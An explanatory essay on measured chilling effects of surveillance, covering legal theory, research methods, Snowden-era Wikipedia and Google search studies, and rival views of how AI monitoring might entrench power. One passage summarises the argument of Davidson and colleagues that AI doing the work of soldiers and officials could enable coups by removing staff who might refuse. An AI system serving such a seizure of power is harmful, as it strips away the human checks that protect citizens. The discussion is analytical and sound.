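# What the measured chilling effects of surveillance predict about AI monitoring and concentrated power

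## What a chilling effect is and how it is measured

PEN America's *Chilling Effects* (2013), a report on a survey of the writers' association's members, describes an unnamed American writer who was considering a book about civil defence during the Cold War. It would have covered the government's plans for a nuclear attack and how ordinary people lived with the threat. News reports had just disclosed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting phone and internet data on a vast scale. The writer wondered how searches for "bomb shelters", "radiation" and "secret plans" would look to an official, and put the idea aside. Such research is legal, and the writer mentioned no warning from anyone.

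What happened to that book is a chilling effect, in which a person holds back from lawful speech, search or association because they fear what may happen if they are observed. It differs from ordinary deterrence because the activity is lawful. A shop camera that deters burglars also has a chilling effect if it keeps a customer away from the shelf of political pamphlets.

Association covers joining a group, going to its meetings or just being seen with its members. In 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other American unions sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over a programme that, the unions allege, uses AI to search visa holders' social media for views the government dislikes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represents the unions, reported that one member decided not to report a wage theft claim. According to the unions'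 *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), some members also stayed out of union elections. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, but they illustrate that the activities people give up can have little to do with politics.

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free speech law. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney traces it to a 1951 article by Paul Freund and to Supreme Court decisions from the next two decades, several of which ruled against anti-communist laws. In a 1964 libel case, the Court reasoned that critics of officials would keep quiet even about things that were true if they had to prove every factual claim or pay unlimited damages.

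### Why people hold back

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the account of chilling effects that most lawyers still use. A speaker may know that what they want to say is lawful, but courts make mistakes, laws can be vague, and even a defendant who wins has to pay for the defence. So a rational speaker weighs the risk of being wrongly punished and sometimes decides that speaking isn't worth it.

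The reasoning fits in one line of arithmetic. A person speaks only if

b > n × w × c

where b is what they gain by speaking, n the chance that the authorities notice, w the chance that the authorities then wrongly treat it as an offence, and c the cost if they do. A vague law raises w and a harsh penalty raises c. Surveillance raises n. If the chance of notice goes from one in a thousand to one in ten, the expected cost of speaking rises a hundredfold, though the law and the penalty have not changed at all.

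Daniel Solove (2007), a privacy scholar, extended the argument to cases with no prospect of prosecution. People may fear that reading or saying certain things will put them on a watch list. They may never learn whether they are on it, or whether being on it has any consequence, such as an extra search at the airport. Agencies make this worse when they keep their uses of data secret, because outsiders can't estimate w or c. Solove expects many people to change their behaviour rather than take the risk.

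Penney considers this picture too narrow and poorly supported. Penney argues that people rarely know what the law says and rarely calculate in the way the theory requires, and cites reviews of crime research that rate the deterrent effect of punishment as "modest to negligible". Penney instead explains chilling effects as conformity. When people are observed and unsure what is safe, they move towards what they take to be the norm. They do what they think others would do, or what they believe someone expects of them, often without noticing. An earlier article, Kaminski and Witnov's *The Conforming Effect* (2015), had already described conformity, as well as silence, as an effect of surveillance. In a later book, whose introduction is titled *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney names four things that strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at the person, and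 the power of whoever is behind it. Penney expects these to add up when several are present.

Conformity can mean silence, but on this account it more often means saying things that fit the group's norms. In a group where abuse is the norm, conformity can increase abuse.

Research on crime supports the case against deterrence less than it seems to. It mostly concerns people with a reason to break the law, whereas someone deciding whether to post a political joke gives up very little by not posting it, so a small fear may be enough to deter them. The conformity theory also has a problem. It allows for both silence and shouting, so it predicts little unless researchers establish, before looking at the results, which norm people had in mind. In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, the sociologist Karen Levy found the argument persuasive and valued it for the empirical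 questions it raises.

The two accounts predict different things. If people are weighing punishment, they should post and search less on risky subjects, then recover once the law becomes clear or the penalty goes away. If they are conforming, the number of posts and searches may hardly change while the content gets blander, and a study that only counts posts will miss this. Blander content isn't proof of conformity, however, because speakers who fear punishment may either say less or say things differently, as the legal scholar Helen Norton (2025) points out in *Fear and Free Speech*.

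### Two things that look similar

People also keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with the state. In the 1970s the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the "spiral of silence". People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be winning and say less when they think they are in the minority. Their view then looks rarer than it is, which quiets more of the people who hold it. An audience of neighbours or colleagues is enough to cause this. It is hard to separate from the effect of surveillance in practice, because peers and the authorities can both see what a person posts on Facebook, and Penney's conformity account counts fear of ostracism as part of the chilling effect. To attribute silence to surveillance, a study has to vary the surveillance while keeping the audience the same.

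Privacy self-protection is easier to distinguish from a chilling effect, because a person who switches to encrypted messages still says what they meant to say. PEN America asked about the two separately. In its survey, 16 per cent of respondents had avoided searches or websites that might look suspicious, and 13 per cent had taken steps to disguise or cover their digital footprints. Penney cites another poll, taken after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from Facebook profiles. Its headline figure for people who changed their behaviour combines changed privacy settings with censored posts, although only the censored posts are a loss of speech.

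### Why the effect is hard to measure

A chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do. Nobody can count the searches people decided not to make, and as Solove notes, nobody can know for certain what people would have said if the government had left them alone. If people's word were enough, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one, but requiring hard data would usually mean requiring data that cannot exist.

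American courts faced this problem long before social scientists did. In 1972 the Supreme Court refused to act on a merely "subjective" chill. Solove collects cases in which lower courts were more receptive. The clearest of these involved something that could be counted, either sales at bookshops where the police had stationed uniformed officers or attendance at churches where immigration agents had recorded the services.

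A further difficulty is that monitoring has a chilling effect only if people know or suspect it is happening, so secret surveillance chills nobody, while a false rumour of surveillance can silence people whom no one is watching. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) builds a model on this point, using "dataveillance" to mean the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave online. In this model, as people's sense of being tracked grows, they think a bad outcome more likely, view posting less more favourably, and become less inclined to post. Data scandals act as "salience shocks" that remind everyone of the tracking at once. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis, not a finding, that a series of such shocks lowers the general level of free communication.

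Research on chilling effects therefore measures what people believe about surveillance at least as much as surveillance itself. A clean comparison group is also hard to find, because people who haven't been reminded of surveillance can already assume they are being watched. "I assume everything I do electronically is subject to monitoring," one of PEN America's writers commented. An experiment that reminded this writer of the NSA might show no effect, even if the writer had been holding back for years.

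### The Snowden revelations

A leak gave researchers a way round part of the problem. In June 2013, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* began publishing stories based on a large store of classified files from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The files showed that the NSA had collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Under a programme called PRISM, it obtained emails, chats and other material from nine internet companies, including Google, Facebook and Apple. With a tool called XKeyscore, its analysts could search databases of emails and browsing histories without prior authorisation. Much of this had been going on for years, but the public learned of it within days, for reasons unrelated to what people were searching for online. That made the leak a natural experiment, which is an event outside researchers' control that changes one thing for many people at a known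 time. Penney, then a doctoral student, saw that the leak made it possible to study the whole online population without designing a laboratory study.

The news was an imperfect experiment because it reached nearly everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison. It also made people curious about the NSA and terrorism, and curiosity increases searches, offsetting any decrease caused by fear.

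### Three ways of studying it

Studies of the leak mostly use an **interrupted time series**. The researcher takes a long run of measurements, such as monthly views of a set of encyclopedia articles. They fit one trend before the event and another after it, and treat the difference as the event's effect. The difference has two parts, a jump and a change of slope. Suppose the articles get a million views a month and are gaining 10,000 each month. Under the old trend, they would get 1,010,000 the next month. If the new trend starts at 810,000, the jump is minus 200,000. If views then fall by 5,000 a month, the slope has changed by minus 15,000, and after a year that change alone has added 180,000 to the monthly shortfall.

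The strength of this design is that it records what large numbers of people did, and for how long. But it assumes that the old trend would have continued, and that assumption becomes less certain the further the trend is projected past the event. Other events can also change the trend. Penney's doctoral thesis, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, which covers the leak and Wikipedia in one of its three case studies, treats war as one such event and gives a second set of results with the outliers removed. Comparison with articles on harmless subjects helps account for anything that changed traffic across the whole site. Page counts don't show why a reader stayed away, or whether they read the same thing somewhere else.

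**Randomised experiments** test whether a reminder of monitoring causes people to change their answers. The researcher randomly chooses who gets the reminder, so that with enough participants the groups differ, on average, only in the reminder. Some experiments put the same person through both conditions and compare the answers, which gives a within-person effect. In an early example from 1980, Gregory White and the psychologist Philip Zimbardo published a study of how surveillance, and the threat of it, affected the opinions people expressed about marijuana. The weakness of these experiments is their lack of realism. A few lines on a screen are a mild form of surveillance, participants in a university study don't expect to be arrested, and the result is often what people say they would do in the next few minutes. The experiments therefore can't show what ten years under a real security service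 would do.

**Surveys** can cover acts that leave no trace, like the book on civil defence, and can ask people for their reasons. Penney's thesis, which also contains the time series, put four hypothetical scenarios to more than 1,200 people. But those who answer a survey may be unrepresentative, and they may misjudge their own behaviour. PEN America's *Surveillance Leaves Writers Wary*, a news report on the association's survey, gives the sample as 528 out of more than 6,000 members, and those members disapproved of the government's data collection far more than the general public did. People who are angry about surveillance may well overstate its effect on them. The most frightened may not reply at all, which would bias the results the other way; one writer who did reply said that "even taking this survey makes me feel somewhat nervous". In the unions' lawsuit, EFF's figure of more than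 60 per cent of UAW members changing their social media activity covers only members who answered the unions' own survey and already knew of the programme, so it does not describe the membership as a whole.

### Reading the numbers

If 20 in 100 people used to search for a subject and 15 in 100 do so now, the share has fallen by five percentage points, or by 25 per cent. Both figures correctly describe the same drop, but the second makes it sound five times as large.

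Experiments often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If willingness to speak is rated from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.3 points. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the reminder would then rank about 42nd from the bottom among 100 people who did not see it, instead of about 50th.

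Odds ratios cause the most confusion. Suppose 50 of 100 people would share a political post, but only 40 of 100 would after a reminder of monitoring. The odds of sharing are 50 to 50, or 1, without the reminder and 40 to 60, or 0.67, with it. Dividing 0.67 by 1 gives an odds ratio of 0.67 (a ratio of 1 would mean no difference). The number of people sharing has fallen by a fifth, but the odds ratio can easily be misread as a drop of a third. For rare acts, the odds ratio is close to the actual change. If sharing falls from 3 in 100 to 2 in 100, the odds ratio is 0.66 and a third fewer people share. An odds ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the starting rate.

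## Four views of what the measurements predict

Researchers who agree on the size of a measured chilling effect can still disagree about what it predicts. If people searched less for certain words after June 2013, that might be an early sign of an effect that will grow with AI monitoring, in which software reads messages and watches footage instead of people. It might also have been a temporary scare. Some political scientists and economists study a different danger, that surveillance keeps rulers in power by exposing their opponents. Others think the outcome depends mostly on the rules that limit those who conduct the surveillance.

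The people who hold these views have rarely argued with each other. One studied Wikipedia readers, another Chinese county budgets, and another the danger of homemade pathogens, so readers sometimes have to infer what their arguments imply about AI monitoring.

### The chill grows with the monitoring

Penney gives the fullest version of this argument in the 2025 book *Chilling Effects*, which shares its title with PEN America's survey report. It builds on Penney's conformity theory, especially the claim that threats compound. According to *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a person who faces surveillance, uncertainty and a personal threat together will "necessarily" be more chilled than someone who faces only one.

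The effect also depends on how personal the threat is. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, Penney said that knowing a whole population is being monitored has some effect on people, but that having good reason to think the authorities have singled out you or your group has a larger one. In the past, a state could watch everyone loosely or a few people closely. Software that builds a profile of each person lets a state watch everyone closely, so on Penney's account it should have a stronger chilling effect than the programmes Snowden disclosed.

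Sometimes the threat of monitoring is enough to chill behavior. Penney told Hendrix about American immigration agents who tell protesters they are now in a database of protesters. Whether or not the database exists, the protesters learn that someone powerful has noticed them, and they don't know what will happen as a result.

The argument then extends from individuals to politics. Suppose people have to read about an issue, talk about it with friends and join a group before they go to a protest. If monitoring cuts the share who go on to each of these four steps by 10 per cent, turnout is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent, of what it would have been. That is a drop of about a third, though a study of any one step would have found a drop of only 10 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that committed people drop out as readily as half-interested ones, which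 is doubtful. But the example shows how small effects on many lawful acts could matter.

Surveillance also helps whoever holds power if critics and reporters are the ones who go quiet. *What Americans Actually Do When the Government Is Watching* (O'Neal, 2015), a review of studies for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the groups with the most at stake are withdrawing from public discussion. After the public learned in 2011 that New York police had used informants to watch mosques and Muslim student groups, Muslims told interviewers that they avoided political discussions and activism. Many were reluctant to call the police even when they were victims of a crime. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union found that journalists were spending so much time protecting their sources that they produced fewer stories.

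Penney concludes that chilling effects produce "more docile people and populations that are easier to control". That would be a form of entrenchment, a lasting drop in the chance that anyone can remove those in power or make them change course.

This last step is the weakest. Because people conform to the norms of their own group, Penney expects pockets of extremism alongside general groupthink. Extremists can bring a government down as well as give it an excuse to take more control, so it isn't clear that conformity overall favours the people in charge. The claim about compounding covers only different threats that affect one person at the same time. It doesn't establish that ten times as much of the same monitoring chills people even twice as much.

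### The effects are small and depend on publicity

In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch reports that the Snowden revelations had a "limited and short-lived" effect on American web users, whom he followed for 30 weeks after the first reports. Their interest in privacy rose, then fell to its old level or below it while the press was still covering the story heavily. The revelations stayed in the news for months and were as likely as any event to produce a large and lasting chill in a democracy.

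Such effects could plausibly fade over time. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that digital surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. In Schauer's terms, someone who has lived under cameras for five years without trouble knows that the chance of being noticed is high, but has learned that the chance of being wrongly punished is low, so they expect less harm from speaking even though the monitoring hasn't decreased.

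Chilling effects also depend on publicity, and citizens hear about monitoring only occasionally. If an agency goes from storing a billion records to storing a trillion, the public sees no change. Multiplying the effect researchers measured in 2013 by the growth in monitoring since then would therefore be a mistake. On this reasoning, AI monitoring will cause a brief dip in searches or posts whenever a scandal breaks, and little change between scandals.

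Judges have also been sceptical, but for different reasons. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided a few months before the leaks, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups. Penney recounts that the Court called their injuries "self-inflicted". Eddington (2026), in *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, objects that this is circular, because plaintiffs have to prove that the government is monitoring them and the government keeps that secret. Eddington, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also notes that Schauer once supported the sceptics. In 1978, Schauer thought the behavioural assumptions behind chilling effects were "most likely unprovable".

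These rulings are weaker evidence about behaviour than people on either side tend to assume, because a court in such a case decides whether a particular plaintiff faces a definite harm. A country could be searching 5 per cent less for sensitive subjects without any one person being able to prove such a harm.

Preibusch's evidence is also limited because it covers interest in privacy and the use of privacy tools, not self-censorship. A person who never looks up encryption may be unworried, or may have stopped reading about anything risky. The findings are good evidence that the leaks didn't cause a large, lasting increase in Americans' concern about privacy, but weaker evidence about what Americans stopped saying.

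The argument from habit also assumes that people relax because nothing happens to them. If AI makes it easy to act on what the cameras record, with a fine or a visit from the police, people will raise their estimates of the risk instead. The sceptics have a reasonable case about monitoring that collects everything and does nothing visible with it, which is roughly what most Americans experienced after 2013. Their evidence doesn't readily apply to a government that punishes people for what it records.

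### Monitoring keeps rulers in power by finding their opponents

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) starts from the problem that people hide what they think when they expect a dictator to punish opposition, which political scientists call preference falsification. The dictator then can't distinguish committed opponents, who might organise a protest, from people with milder complaints, who would join only if others did.

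Without digital surveillance, a government can't easily tell who is likely to organise protests. It could arrest people more or less at random, but that provokes a backlash and damages the economy. It could try to buy off its fiercest opponents, but they are expensive to win over and may take the money and protest anyway. So it spends on public services and welfare for everybody, which gives the mildly discontented less reason to join a protest. Once digital surveillance lets the police identify the likely organisers, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everyone content. Xu therefore predicts more arrests and less spending on public services and welfare, and finds both in Chinese counties that had completed a police surveillance system called the Golden Shield.

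Arrests of this kind are a form of targeted repression, which means arresting, dismissing or harassing individuals identified through monitoring. Xu concludes that when a dictator understands the public better, ordinary citizens get more repression and fewer services.

Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) report that Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police. They describe a cycle in which AI helps the government suppress unrest, and government contracts help AI firms improve their products. They say in a footnote that they don't "(yet)" attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

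Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the point about staff much further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom could refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. Their argument covers AI labour in general, including surveillance.

The argument is that rulers fall when their opponents organise or their own staff stop obeying. Monitoring finds the organisers early, and automation reduces the number of staff whose obedience matters. Neither effect requires the general public to fall silent, and even secret monitoring can identify organisers. Someone who accepts this argument would look at arrests and police payrolls, and would learn little from a survey of self-censorship.

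Silence may even hurt the ruler. In Xu's theory, fear makes opponents hide their views, so a population that has learned to say nothing gives the police less information. This counts against the idea that every chilling effect helps whoever is in power. The ruler's problem is smaller than it used to be, because phone locations and camera footage reveal things that people can't hide by staying silent.

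The theory's main limit is that Xu confines it to stable dictatorships that don't depend on oil or similar income. Xu also points out that the Snowden leaks led Western democracies, where courts and public opinion have more influence, to cut back significantly on government surveillance. Evidence from Chinese counties can't settle what would happen in a country where voters can remove the government.

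It can also be hard to separate repression from chilling in a real case. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* describes the case of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist in New York. In August 2020 dozens of police officers surrounded his flat over his alleged use of a megaphone at a protest months earlier. Video showed officers with a facial recognition report that contained a photo from his Instagram account. They left without arresting him, and the charges he later faced came to nothing. Ingram has since toned down his campaigning and turned down what he called a dream job. Penney presents this as a chilling effect, and it is one, but successful targeted repression has the same result. For predicting the effect of AI monitoring, it would be more useful to know how activists who had only read about Ingram in the news responded.

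### Rules decide the outcome, and some monitoring may be worth having

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that mass monitoring may be necessary for safety. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Physics does not allow it, but nobody knew that in advance, and Bostrom sees no guarantee that the next dangerous discovery will be as hard to use. His hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless governments become far better at policing and at cooperating with each other. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade.

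The argument for surveillance goes roughly like this:

1. A future invention, perhaps in biotechnology, may allow one person or a small group to kill millions with materials that anyone can get.
2. Some people would use it whatever the penalty. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000.
3. Other defences fail in at least some of these cases. Punishment doesn't deter such people. Censorship fails once someone else makes the same discovery, and nobody can lock away materials as common as glass.
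4. That leaves catching people while they prepare, which means watching everyone closely enough to notice.
5. A system that can do this takes years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. So it would have to exist before anyone knew it was needed.

Bostrom estimates that changing the minds of half the would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed could equally well be one, ten, a hundred, a thousand and so on, then halving the would-be destroyers makes a difference only if the number needed is more than half the current total but no more than the whole. On a scale that spans three to six factors of ten, that band covers about 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

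Bostrom describes a possible system of full surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask questions or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world output. At today's population, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

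Bostrom told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*). The paper leaves open whether its hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of such a system would outweigh the harms. Its argument also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it does not support using that power against dissidents.

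Bostrom acknowledges most of the risks Penney and Xu warn about. People who think everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and despots could use the surveillance system to protect themselves from rebellion. Even a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for whoever came to power next. As a remedy, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties would have to approve any use of the system and each official would see only the information a decision required. Bostrom adds that a system built carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one a frightened government throws together in a crisis, but doesn't estimate how likely the safeguards are to work.

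*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) questions Bostrom's premises, including how many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand. Heavy policing might also radicalise some people and so increase the number who want to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that watching citizens does little to stop governments from attacking each other, and suggests that it may be prudent to start with narrower measures. One is to have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone, so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. That would leave almost everybody's speech and movements unmonitored, and it seems much better than worldwide surveillance unless the danger turns out to be very broad.

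Governments already run more modest kinds of mass monitoring, and some people who have examined them think they are worth having. In 2016 the British Parliament was debating a bill that gave the intelligence agencies four "bulk" powers. Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* explains that a power is bulk when much of the data it collects has nothing to do with current targets. The agencies could intercept communications, collect records of who contacted whom, hold large sets of personal data, and hack devices over a wide area. The opposition Labour Party called for an independent review, and David Anderson, a senior barrister and then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, conducted it.

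Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) reported that Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) found "a proven operational case" for three of the powers and a "distinct (though not yet proven)" case for bulk hacking. Anderson saw no viable alternative to bulk interception. But he stressed in a post on the website of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation that the review looked only at whether the powers were useful and whether other methods could have done as well. Ministers had not asked whether the powers were proportionate or the safeguards strong enough. Anderson's findings therefore support the claim that some mass monitoring works, but provide no evidence that rules can keep it within bounds.

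In *Power and Constraint* (2012), Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who had been a senior Justice Department lawyer under George W. Bush, argues that courts, Congress, journalists, inspectors general and human rights lawyers constrained the president far more after the attacks of September 2001 than critics admitted. He also argues that the policies that survived these checks gained legitimacy as a result. A check on surveillance is any person, body or rule outside the monitoring agency that can expose, limit or end its monitoring. The book came out a year before Snowden's leaks. A critic could take the leaks as proof that the checks had been failing, and Goldsmith's supporters could reply that a leak to the press is one of the checks.

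### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about five questions. Preibusch didn't study protest, and Beraja and colleagues studied only China, so some of these answers extend an argument further than its author did.

| Question | The chill grows | The effects fade | Monitoring finds opponents | Rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does known surveillance cause a lasting change in search and speech? | Yes, often without people noticing | No, it passes as people get used to it | Perhaps, but this is the lesser matter | It may, which is a cost to weigh against safety |
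| Does it weaken association and protest? | Yes, especially among groups with the most to fear | Only where people see others punished | Yes, mainly because police arrest organisers | It depends on who may use the data, and for what |
| Does cheaper, fuller monitoring chill more? | Yes, above all when it feels personal | Not unless people hear about it | Not necessarily, but it catches more people | Probably, if it is close to total |
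| Do individual effects add up to entrenchment? | Yes | No | Entrenchment doesn't depend on them | Only if the checks fail |
| Do checks hold? | Often not, since courts dismiss most claims about surveillance | The measurements don't say | Not in dictatorships, and less elsewhere if AI replaces staff | They can, if people design them well and early |

The sharpest conflict is between Penney and Preibusch over whether the effect lasts, but both could be partly right. Penney expects general awareness of monitoring to chill people less than a personal threat does, and the habituation that Chen and Zhan describe is most likely where monitoring has no visible consequences. If people forget about anonymous data collection but not about a police officer who knows their name, then AI's effect depends on whether it makes monitoring feel personal.

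The chill could fade and monitoring could still keep rulers in power. Both together would be worse than either alone, because people who have stopped worrying about surveillance leave fuller records for the police to search. A summary of Xu's later research, which Rutgers (2022) published to announce a talk, says that digital surveillance deters political participation, as in-person surveillance does, but can expand quickly without much resistance because people find it unintrusive. If so, a government could silence some people and still compile a list of opponents, with little public anger to restrain it.

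People who think the chill is small also have more reason to accept Bostrom's argument or Anderson's, since the monitoring would suppress less speech. They would still need the checks on it to work. The argument of Davidson and co-authors is a problem for Bostrom's hopes, because structured transparency only works if several independent people can refuse permission. A government that can run its monitoring with AI and a few loyal staff has fewer such people to deal with and can more easily replace those who refuse.

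## What people search for and read once they know they are watched

The debate over whether the chilling effect lasts relies on a few studies of what people looked up online in the months around June 2013. The studies measured different things, and the figures quoted from them are easy to misread.

### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney (2016) chose topics from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used to monitor social media. The "terrorism" part of the list included "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "nuclear enrichment", and Penney matched 48 of its keywords to articles in the English Wikipedia. Penney used the list to avoid picking topics by hand, so readers didn't need to know that it existed.

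To check whether people might avoid these subjects, Penney asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for looking each one up, and how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average ratings were 1.95 for trouble and 2.62 for avoidance. Avoidance ratings varied widely by subject, with "dirty bomb" averaging 3.45 and "Nigeria" 2.07.

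Penney then added up the views of all 48 articles for each month from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total. Each page load counts as a view, so one person who opens an article five times adds five views. This gave 17 monthly totals from before the leak and 15 from after it, counting June 2013 as after.

Penney's study gives two figures for the fall in views, and both still circulate. Average monthly views fell from 2,775,709 to 2,249,095, which Penney reports as about 19.5 per cent (the printed averages give 19.0). The interrupted time series shows an immediate loss of 995,085 views, or more than 30 per cent of the May 2013 total. Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where Penney was a fellow, announced the result as a drop of nearly 30 per cent.

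The figures differ because readership was rising before the leak. Penney's fitted line for that period rises from about 2.4 million views in January 2012 to about 3.15 million in May 2013, so its average is well below its final level. The line for the period after the leak starts at about 2.2 million and rises to 2.3 million. Comparing the averages of the two lines gives a drop of 19 per cent, while comparing the end of the first with the start of the second gives a drop of over 30 per cent. The larger figure is the better measure of a sudden break, provided that the earlier rise was a real trend, not a temporary surge.

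The article on Hamas distorts the results. It usually drew about 72,000 views a month, but it drew 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting in Gaza. When Penney left it out, the immediate drop shrank to 24 per cent, and the trend after the leak changed from a slight rise to a fall of about 26,000 views a month. Before June 2013, views of the remaining articles had been growing by about 41,000 a month.

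The timing of the spikes caused this. The first raised the line before the leak. The second tilted the later line upwards, which lowered its starting point and hid the decline that followed. Penney takes that decline as evidence of a long-term and "possibly even permanent" effect. Leaving the page out was reasonable, and Penney reports the results both ways. But the evidence for a permanent effect appears only when that page, one of 48, is removed, so it isn't very robust.

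### What happened to other articles

Measured the same way, views of all English Wikipedia fell by about 15 per cent in June 2013. Penney subtracted this from the terrorism articles' drop of just under 25 per cent, which left about 10 percentage points. Penney also compared the terrorism articles with more closely related articles, found using other headings in the DHS list, on security agencies, such as the Coast Guard, and on infrastructure, such as airports. For these comparisons, Penney narrowed the terrorism group to 30 of the articles that raters had found most sensitive.

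The drops in this table are Penney's figures. The monthly trends are calculated from the coefficients in the article's appendix and expressed as a share of the fitted level in June 2013.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism (without Hamas) | 24% | −1.1% |
| 30 of the most sensitive of these | 26% | −1.8% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19% | −1.1% |
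| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −1.5% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +0.8% |

Penney concludes that the leak had no substantial effect on the comparison articles. This is clearly right for the infrastructure articles, but the evidence on the security articles is less clear. Penney describes their drop as statistically insignificant, yet the appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, meaning that a drop this large would occur about once in a hundred times if nothing had changed. After correcting for the similarity between neighbouring months, the security drop shrinks to 7 per cent and is no longer significant, while the terrorism drop is 25 per cent.

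So the part of the drop specific to terrorism could be anywhere from 7 percentage points (26 minus 19) to 24 (26 minus 2), depending on the comparison. Penney fitted each group separately and didn't estimate the difference between them with a margin of error, so it is hard to say which end of the range to prefer.

If fear caused the drop, the articles people would least like to be seen reading should have lost the most readers. Penney's numbers allow a rough test. Penney cut 17 of the original 47 articles, nearly all because raters found them less sensitive, such as those on Nigeria, Pakistan, pirates and nationalism. Subtracting the results for the remaining 30 from the results for all 47 shows that the 17 lost about 22 per cent of their views at once, only slightly less than the more sensitive articles lost.

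The test is imperfect. One of the 17 was ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of some bombs. Penney removed it because of a single extreme month, and that month may have affected the result. A nervous reader might also avoid reading about both Pakistan and car bombs. But the pattern fits a general loss of interest in wars and militant groups about as well as it fits fear of the NSA.

### Google searches

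Alex Marthews, who runs the advocacy group Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, studied an earlier step, what people type into a search engine. They collected data on 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners (Marthews and Tucker, 2014). A revised draft, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), describes the method in detail.

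About half of the terms came from the same DHS list that Penney later used. Another 101 were embarrassing but unrelated to security, and came from a group of people at a start-up centre in Massachusetts. The last 50 were Google's top searches of 2013, included as a neutral comparison. Nearly 6,000 online workers then rated one term each on several measures, including how likely it was to get them into trouble with the government or a friend.

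The data came from Google Trends, which doesn't publish the number of searches. It gives an index from 0 to 100 based on a term's share of all searches in a country, so a term's index can fall while the number of people searching for it rises. Marthews and Tucker modelled the index for each term, country and week as

index = term + country + week + β × (sensitivity × after 6 June 2013)

The first three parts adjust for lasting differences in popularity between search terms, differences between countries, and changes in searches from week to week. The remaining part, β, measures how much further searches for sensitive terms fell than searches for other terms once the leaks began.

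Searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by 2.1 index points relative to other terms, on an index that averaged about 13 across all terms. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 in the other ten countries. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend also fell in those ten countries, but not in the United States.

People quote this result as either 5 per cent or 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure comes from the first draft and covers only American searches for government-sensitive terms. Tucker gave it in a letter that Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The 10 per cent figure comes from the introduction to the 2015 draft and covers all eleven countries. Penney's article used the older figure for comparison, which helped keep it in use.

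The regression in the 2015 draft implies a larger effect than either, since a fall of two points from an average of 13 is about 15 per cent. The effect is larger partly because the regression measures the fall relative to other terms, whose searches rose slightly. The 15 per cent is approximate, because sensitive terms may have a different average from the rest. A later version of the paper widened the sample to 41 countries. The abstract of Marthews and Tucker's 2017 handbook chapter, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, refers to "a meaningful chilling effect" but doesn't give a percentage.

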